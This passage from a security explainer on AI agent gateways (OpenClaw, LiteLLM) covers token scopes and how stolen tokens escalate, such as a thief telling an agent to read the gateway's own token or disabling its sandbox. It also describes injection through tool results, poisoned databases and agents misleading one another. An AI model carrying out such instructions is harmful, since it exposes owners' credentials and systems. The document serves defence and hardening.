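| Read | can read | no control | can view status | no access |
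| Write | can read | can direct agents and call tools | can relay ordinary commands to nodes | cannot change it directly |
| Administrative | can read | full control | full control | full control |

A pairing token is now the least useful to a thief. Before version 2026.3.11, a thief could turn one into an administrative token. Now, someone who connects with a device's token and has no administrative scope can manage only that device. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*, the gateway reveals a replacement token only to a device that requested its own replacement. A thief who has copied the whole device identity could still request a replacement and keep it, which would probably lock out the real device. Pairing scope does not let the thief follow any conversations.

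A thief with a read token can see messages, agand tool results as the gateway sends them to connected readers, much as outsiders could with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent before its fix. The thief can also read old conversations. They cannot open the gateway's configuration, which OpenClaw reserves for administrators, but the conversations may contain passwords and keys that work on other systems regardless of the token's scope. If one of these is the shared secret, the thief can reconnect as an administrator.

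A write token is much more dangerous, though how much depends on what the agents are allowed to do. If they can run commands on the host without approval, as they can by default for a single trusted operator, a thief could tell an agent to look for the gateway's own token in the configuration file. A thief with write scope could therefore gain administrative access even if every permission check works.

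Limiting a token to write scope becomes more useful once the owner turns on approvals or sandboxes the agents. A thief with write scope can still ask an agent to do something harmful, but cannot remove those restrictions through the gateway's settings. With an administrative token, the thief could remove them first, as depthfirst's researcher did in his attack. Administrative scope also lets its holder assign people new roles or change what a role allows.

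Session scopes are therefore a better choice than write scope for an owner who wants to give a script or a colleague limited access. A thief with sessions.write can continue only the victim's own work and cannot call tools across the gateway. The stolen login can still do harm, because that work may involve a powerful agent.

### The shared secret ignores the limits

OpenClaw's gateway has an always-on web interface for calling a single tool directly. When a caller uses the shared secret there, the gateway ignores any shorter list of scopes the caller sends. According to OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API*, it grants admin, approvals, pairing, read, write and talk.secrets instead. The interface for reading session history treats the secret the same way.

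Even if the gateway honored a client's request for fewer scopes, a thief with the shared secret could request all of them. The main problem is that the owner cannot issue a version of the secret with fewer rights. A script that only checks the gateway's status once a day needs few rights, but if it logs in with the shared secret and leaks it, whoever finds the secret gets administrative scope.

These interfaces also lack device approval, which serves as a second check on other remote connections. Anyone who has the secret and can reach the interfaces over the network can send a request. OpenClaw's developers tell owners not to expose it to the public internet.

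By default, the interface blocks 12 tools whatever the caller's rights, including those for running commands, changing files, scheduling jobs, reconfiguring the gateway and sending commands to nodes. This limit is sensible because it does not depend on the token. A thief can still call other tools that the gateway's policy allows, including those on connected MCP servers, and OpenClaw adds no approval prompt to each call. The thief cannot use MCP servers that require each person's own login, because the shared secret does not identify anyone.

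An owner can also remove tools from the blocked list. If they unblock the tool for running commands, blocking the file-editing tools achieves little, because commands can edit files too.

The blocked list matters less if the owner has enabled another interface, off by default, that lets programs built for OpenAI's service talk to OpenClaw's agents. According to OpenClaw's *OpenAI chat completions*, requests to this interface run as normal agent work, with whatever tools the chosen agent may use. The shared secret again carries all six scopes. A thief who could not run a command directly might ask an agent to run it instead.

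On these interfaces, the gateway applies the scopes that callers with a verified identity declare, but it grants the same six scopes if they declare none. These callers can therefore choose their own limit unless the proxy sets the list of scopes or the owner has configured roles, which also cap these requests.

### Write scope reaches across the gateway

A role can hide other people's sessions from its members, but write scope weakens that separation. OpenClaw warns that someone with write scope can still call tools and relay ordinary node commands for the whole gateway, regardless of which sessions they are allowed to see. If a stolen token's role hides another user's session, the thief may still be able to ask an unsandboxed agent about it, since such agents can search every session by default.

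Read scope has a similar gap because roles do not filter some diagnostic records that cover everyone on the gateway. OpenClaw's developers accept this because they treat the gateway as one trust boundary. Owners need to know this when they choose a role's scopes, because a thief with a stolen guest token can do more than the role's name suggests if the role has write scope, even under strict session rules.

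Device scopes also give less protection on connections from the gateway's own machine, because by default the gateway silently approves new devices and requests for broader scopes over trusted local connections. These include connections forwarded from elsewhere through SSH, a standard tool for remote logins. OpenClaw justifies this by noting that someone with ordinary SSH access could already read the shared secret from the machine.

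That reasoning does not hold for every setup. Some SSH keys allow forwarding connections but not reading files, and people may share a computer without access to one another's accounts. OpenClaw's developers advise turning off automatic local approval in these situations. Otherwise, someone with limited access might obtain a more powerful token than intended.

### Separation of duties

Least privilege limits what one token can do, but some actions are dangerous enough that no single token should permit them. Saltzer and Schroeder compare requiring two credentials to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If different people keep the keys, one theft or one dishonest person is not enough to open the box.

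The US standards agency NIST built a related idea, separation of duties, into its model of role-based access control, which became an American national standard in 2004. Under separation of duties, the person who requests a payment, for example, should not also approve it. The model can enforce this statically, by barring anyone from holding two conflicting roles, or dynamically, by letting a person hold both but not use them in the same session.

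OpenClaw's write and approvals scopes could be split between two people. The person with write scope asks an agent to run a command, and the person with approvals scope decides whether it may run. If the owner had turned on approval prompts, a thief with only one of the two tokens could not run a command alone.

The maintainer role in OpenClaw's example has both the scope to start commands and the scope to approve them. So do devices that a trusted proxy approves automatically under the default list. An attacker with one such stolen login could start a command and approve it. Administrative scope always includes both scopes, so an owner who wants to keep these powers separate has to split the two scopes and also keep administrative tokens out of everyday use.

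Requiring separate keys to propose and approve a command may be more trouble than it is worth for someone who runs a personal assistant alone, though approving commands from a second device would still help if only one device's credentials leaked. For a team, the main drawback is delay. The two keys also need to be stored separately. In the October attack on LiteLLM's software releases, one attacker held tokens that could both propose and approve a change.

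### Kubernetes' rule on granting rights

Limiting a stolen token's rights is not enough if the thief can use the token to change those limits. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user can open a file and, if not, whether the user can change who may open it or change who may make that decision. A token is properly kept from a file only if the answer is no at every step.

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines. According to its *Using RBAC Authorization*, users cannot create or edit a role that contains permissions they do not already have. For example, a user who cannot list secrets across the whole cluster cannot create a role that allows it. OpenClaw's token rotation and LiteLLM's key lists lacked this subset rule.

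Kubernetes applies the rule again when someone assigns a role. Otherwise, a user who could not write an administrator's role could assign themselves the existing one. The user's own permissions must also cover the area where the role will apply, so someone with rights in only one namespace, a section of the cluster, cannot grant rights over the whole cluster.

The rule has two exceptions. A permission called "escalate" lets its holder put any permission into a role, and one called "bind" lets its holder assign a role without having its rights. In Kubernetes' example of "bind", a user may assign three standard roles in only one namespace. This is useful for help desk staff who set up accounts but don't need those accounts' access. The user is a valuable target, because a thief with their token could assign themselves one of the roles. But an administrator can search for the permission by name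 to find everyone who holds it. OpenClaw's rotation flaw accidentally created a similar power that administrators would not have known to look for.

Someone also has to grant the first rights on a new cluster, when nobody has rights to pass on yet. Kubernetes solves this with a built-in group whose members are full administrators. A subset rule can't limit a token that belongs to that group, just as it can't limit an administrative token on OpenClaw.

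Kubernetes enforces the check in the interface for editing roles, so it applies even if the cluster uses another system to authorise ordinary requests. However, the check covers only explicit grants, and programs on a cluster run under service accounts that have their own rights. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if an administrator gives those accounts full rights, anyone who can start a program gains full access to the cluster without editing a role. A write token on OpenClaw poses the same problem when OpenClaw's agents have more access to the host than the token's holder does.

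## Separate gateways, bound tokens and recovery after a leak

Anyone with an administrative token can change a gateway's scopes and roles, and a faulty permission check can make those scopes and roles ineffective. Owners therefore also need limits that the gateway's administrators cannot lift. Owners can run separate gateways, so that each token gives access to less, or use tokens that are hard for a thief to use. They can also keep other services' credentials away from the agents.

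### One gateway per tenant

A tenant is a person, team or customer whose data other tenants should not be able to reach. OpenClaw's developers tell anyone hosting tenants who do not trust one another to run a complete gateway for each. Each gateway, called a cell in OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, runs in its own container, with its own token, stored data, messaging accounts, service credentials and network. Fleet, OpenClaw's tool for managing cells, is still experimental.

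Suppose an agency runs assistants for ten clients. A leaked administrative token exposes all ten clients' conversations and accounts if they share a gateway, but only one client's if each has its own cell. The thief still controls everything in that cell, but cannot use a missing role check to reach the others, because the cells do not share a gateway.

Shared credentials can undo this separation. If the agency gave every cell the same GitHub account, a thief could take the account's token from one cell and use it to reach the other clients' code.

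By default, a cell can also open connections to any outside address, so a thief who runs commands in it can send data out. Fleet supports two container programs, Podman and Docker. An owner can block all outgoing connections with Podman, but has to write firewall rules on the host when using Docker. A cell that uses an outside model or Telegram needs some outgoing connections, so allowing a short list of addresses is usually more practical than blocking them all.

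### From containers to separate machines

OpenClaw's developers describe three levels of isolation between cells.

| Level | What separates the cells | When OpenClaw recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened containers | Separate containers with few system privileges and limits on memory and processing | Tenants trust the host and its operator |
| Stronger isolation | gVisor, Kata Containers or small virtual machines | The agents' work carries a higher risk |
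| Separate machines | Separate virtual or physical machines with separate administration | Tenants are hostile or do not trust the same operator |

Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from inside one cell might reach all the others. gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting a program's requests to the kernel. Kata runs the container in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who escapes the container then reaches only that virtual machine, according to the example OpenClaw setup from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project. Fleet turns on neither, so the owner has to configure the container software to use one.

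The first level is enough to confine a stolen token to one gateway. The stronger levels confine the programs that the token's holder can start, which matters because an administrative token generally lets its holder run commands.

On the first two levels, the host's administrator can read every cell's data and see each cell's gateway token by inspecting the container. Anyone who stole that administrator's login could get the tokens for all the cells.

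An owner can also put limits on the machines that carry out an agent's work. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a node can run each session it hosts in a separate container, under settings stored on the node. The gateway's request to start a session cannot change those settings. A thief with an administrative token therefore could not turn off the container with one request, the way depthfirst's researcher turned off the gateway's sandbox. But if the node also accepts ordinary system commands from the gateway, the thief might be able to use them to edit the settings.

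### The most protected tier

Large companies already separate their most powerful systems from the rest. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* sorts systems into three planes. The data and workload plane holds business applications and their data. Staff use the management plane to deploy and configure those applications. The control plane consists mainly of identity systems and controls who may access what. The control plane grew out of "Tier 0", the most protected level in Microsoft's older model for Windows networks.

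Microsoft's earlier *Enterprise access model* gives the main rule that nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one, whether through an attack or by misusing a legitimate process.

Microsoft uses "control plane" more narrowly than people who build agent systems do. An agent gateway both configures agents and enforces their permissions, so it belongs partly to both of the upper planes. Microsoft lists AI agents as one way to reach a company's systems, but does not assign their gateways to a plane.

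A gateway's protection should depend on what its credentials can control. A gateway that can create administrators or publish software needs as much protection as the company's identity system, while one that can only call models and read a calendar needs less. By this standard, the LiteLLM company's agent platform needed either as much protection as the company's releases or a GitHub token with fewer permissions.

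In Microsoft's design, administrators reach the control plane only from privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administration, and hold their rights for a limited time. Keeping ordinary browsing off the computer used for administration would probably have prevented the OpenClaw link attack, which needed the owner to open a malicious page in the browser that stored the token. For someone with a personal assistant, a separate browser profile used only for the control page is more practical than a second computer. It would have given much of the same protection because the profile that opened the link would not have held the token.

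### Tokens that expire quickly

OpenClaw can send an agent's coding work to a cloud worker, a temporary machine that connects back to the gateway. The gateway issues a new credential for each assignment. The credential works only for a fixed list of functions and expires after ten minutes, so someone who found a copy in a log the next day could not use it. The worker holds no lasting key for a model, GitHub or a cloud account, because the gateway makes the model calls itself.

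Short credential lifetimes help most when an attacker finds a leak late. The attacker who logged in to the LiteLLM company's agent platform used a master key that had leaked 136 days earlier. Even a 30-day limit would have stopped that login.

A short token lifetime helps much less against a thief who acts immediately. A ten-minute token would still have worked for the thief who tested hrbrmstr's planted credentials within ten seconds. A thief with a short-lived administrative token might also use it to create a permanent one. Requiring a fresh login before anyone creates a long-lived token would make this harder.

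*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes a faster way to withdraw access. The server that issues tokens notifies other services as soon as it revokes one, so they can reject it before it expires, but someone still has to notice the theft first.

### Tokens that need a key

A bearer token works for anyone who has it. A bound token works only with a particular private key, which the client keeps and never sends. One way to do this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard that Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449*:

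1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key, and proves that it holds the private key when it requests a token.
2. The server ties the new token to the public key.
3. For every later request, the client signs a proof that covers the request's address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token.
4. The receiving server checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if anything does not match.

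A thief who copies only a bound token from a log or database cannot use it without its key. Copying a proof as well helps the thief little, because each proof works for only one address and HTTP method, and servers should accept it for only seconds or minutes. If OpenClaw's control page had used a bound token, the malicious link would have given the attacker a token without its key and a proof for the wrong server.

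OpenClaw already checked for a signature from each client's device key. This did not stop the link attack because the stolen token was not tied to one device, so the gateway accepted it with a signature from the attacker's own key.

The server also has to make the check every time. OpenClaw's gateway could skip the device check whenever a connection request contained a token, even though it had not yet verified the token. An attacker could avoid the check by sending a meaningless token. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.2.2.

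Mutual TLS is another way to bind a token. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how a server can record the certificate's fingerprint with a token and then refuse that token on any connection that uses a different certificate.

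This suits scripts and servers better than people, because browsers tend to interrupt the user to choose a certificate. It is also harder to set up behind a proxy that decrypts the connection, since the proxy has to pass the certificate's details on to the gateway. The standard does not cover how to do this safely, and a thief could forge those details if the gateway accepted them from anyone.

Neither method protects a client on which an attacker can run code. The attacker can copy a private key stored in an ordinary file along with the token. If the key is in hardware that does not release it, the attacker can still use the hardware to sign requests while the client is online. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker could also prepare DPoP proofs with future dates and use them later. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent random value from the server.

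Binding also leaves the token's rights unchanged. An attacker who can use an administrator's bound token and its key, for example through malware on the administrator's laptop, still has full control.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

An agent gateway often calls other services for a user. If it forwards the user's own token to a calendar service, a leak there could expose everything the token can reach. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an alternative, token exchange, in which the gateway sends the user's token to an authorisation server and receives a different one for the calendar service. In one of their examples, the new token lasts only a minute.

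The standard allows the new token to be narrower but does not require it. The authorisation server's own policy decides, so it still needs something like the subset rule. A request for several services can also produce more rights than intended, because it asks for every listed scope at every listed service:

{read, write} × {calendar, code repository} = 4 rights

A gateway that needed only to read the calendar and write to the repository would, in a single exchange, also request permission to write to the calendar and read the repository. Using two separate exchanges would avoid this.

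*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested how much narrow credentials help after a model has made a bad decision. In a controlled local experiment, 1,649 requests outside the permitted task succeeded with broad credentials, and none succeeded under three narrower arrangements. This is good evidence that the restrictions worked as designed. The experiment did not measure harm from requests within the permitted rights, and an administrative token's rights cover most requests a thief would make.

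Token exchange also does not protect the original token, which normally stays valid afterwards. If the authorisation server does not check which program is asking, a thief can exchange a stolen token for others. Revoking the original does not automatically revoke tokens already obtained with it, which is another reason to give those tokens short lifetimes.

The next table compares the three measures.

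| Leak | Short life | Bound key | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a token in an old log | Stops use after expiry | Stops use without the key | Limits the damage if the log held only the narrower token |
| A connected service leaks a token it received | Limits the time for misuse | Stops use without the key | Limits misuse to the rights of the narrower token |
| An attacker runs code on the client | Little help, since the attacker can take each new token | Little help while the client is online | No protection for the original token |
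| An attacker controls the gateway | Little help, since the gateway receives new tokens | Little help, since the attacker can use the gateway's keys | Little help, since the gateway can request more tokens |

LiteLLM's master key and OpenClaw's shared secret are bearer credentials that stay valid until someone replaces them. These measures help only if the owner keeps such secrets out of everyday use.

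### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can leak a key only if it can read the key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes a vault that lets an agent make authenticated requests without seeing the key. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub. A trusted component outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the request only if the request is going to that connector's configured address.

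The researchers tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code inside the agent's environment in two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, a service for economic data. They wrote down the expected result of each of 16 probes in advance, and all 16 met their security expectations:

- The code made an authenticated GitHub request without holding a credential.
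- None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
- Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no credential, and OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of one.
- The code could not reach the metadata services that supply cloud credentials at Amazon and Google.

The successful GitHub request shows that the environment could reach the network. No secret leaked, but the FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a request header and FRED expected it in the web address.

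Sixteen probes of one product by its own developers are only a basic check. The researchers did not test redirects or a configured service controlled by an attacker. They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. By their own judgement, the risk score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. Even if an agent cannot read a GitHub key, it can still use the key to delete a repository if the key's permissions allow it.

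Such a vault would have helped with leaks like the one in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, whose output included deployment credentials. It offers less protection against a thief with an administrative token, who could direct the agent to use the connectors. If the token also allowed changes to the vault, the thief might point a connector at their own server and receive the key. Kenney and colleagues did not verify the vault's administrative controls, so an owner has good reason to give the vault different administrators from the gateway, or at least a separate login.

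### Rules for what agents may do

Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides what a program may do, and the program cannot change that policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) applies this to agents. Its system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database and tracks how information moves between them. SEAgent can then use its rules to allow an action, block it or ask the user.

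The researchers define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. By this definition, an agent that reads a malicious web page and then sends an unrequested email has escalated its privileges, even if its token permits sending emails.

SEAgent stopped every attack in tests that covered hidden instructions in tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and agents that misled one another. It completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection, while IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, completed up to 34% fewer. In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised the rate of completed goals by up to 10.7% and cut how much text the models processed by more than 38%, with similar response times. Protection outside these benchmarks depends on someone writing suitable rules and labelling the tools correctly.

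SEAgent defends against manipulated agents, not stolen administrative tokens. It assumes that an attacker can tamper with what agents read or add an untrusted agent, but cannot interfere directly with the running system, so it does not cover a thief who can edit its rules. Even a thief with a limited token is a problem, because the system may treat the thief's instructions as the user's real request. A rule that blocks certain actions for everyone, such as sending customer records to an outside address, could still help.

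### Recovering from a leak

Updating the gateway does not cancel stolen credentials or remove what an intruder added to it. Replacing credentials without updating can also fail, because an attacker who had read LiteLLM's master key through its SQL injection flaw could have read the new key the same way.

A full recovery has five steps, and the gateway should stay off the network until the owner has finished them and installed the update:

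1. Revoke the leaked token and close its connections.
2. Replace the gateway's own secret and every credential the gateway held.
3. Review the administrators, the keys they issued and the paired devices.
4. Check the callbacks, guardrails, plugins and other settings.
5. Rebuild the server if the thief may have run code on it.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* likewise starts with containment. The owner stops the gateway, limits it to local connections and blocks risky messages. The logs are worth copying before the computer is restarted, because OpenClaw stores them by default in a temporary folder that some systems clear on restart. The logs and conversation transcripts can show what the thief did and which other secrets they saw.

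The owner then has to confirm that the old token no longer works. If the LiteLLM company had tried even once to log in with the old master key, it would have found that the key was still valid.

The owner also has to revoke or replace credentials for other services. Removing a GitHub token from the gateway's settings does not cancel it, so the owner has to revoke it at GitHub. OpenClaw's instructions also cover the logins for messaging channels, the keys for model providers and the secrets stored on every computer that connects to the gateway. If the thief could read conversations, the owner should also replace any passwords that people pasted into them. On LiteLLM, unless the operator also changes the salt key, a thief who copied it could decrypt new provider keys from a later copy of the database.

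The third step is to find access that does not depend on the original token. On OpenClaw, the owner should look for unfamiliar devices, since an intruder may have approved one. OpenClaw applies a version of the subset rule to revocation, so someone without administrative scope cannot revoke a token broader than their own. This keeps a thief with a limited token from locking out the administrators, but a team member without that scope who finds an intruder's administrative device also needs an administrator to remove it.

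For the fourth step, OpenClaw's instructions list the settings that control network exposure, logins, who may message the agent, and tools with extra rights, followed by a rerun of the gateway's security audit. The audit can find dangerous settings but may miss a harmless-looking one that the thief added, so the owner also needs to compare the configuration with a copy from before the leak. On LiteLLM, the comparison includes the hidden callbacks.

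An owner should generally assume that a thief with an administrative token ran code, because both gateways let administrators do so. Logs that show no sign of this are reassuring only if the thief could not have altered them. Obsidian Security advises LiteLLM operators to verify the deployed code, but a thief with root access could also have altered the tools used for that check. Installing a trusted release on a clean machine is safer than searching the old machine for every change.

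If an attacker may have run code on the server, the owner should revoke the old credentials immediately but must rebuild the server before entering new ones. Otherwise, malicious code left on the server could copy each new key, as it did in the RAGFlow break-in that Microsoft investigated.

Obsidian Security recommends LiteLLM 1.83.14 or later, but operators need at least 1.84.0 to stop the gateway from accepting meaningless tokens for its MCP tools.
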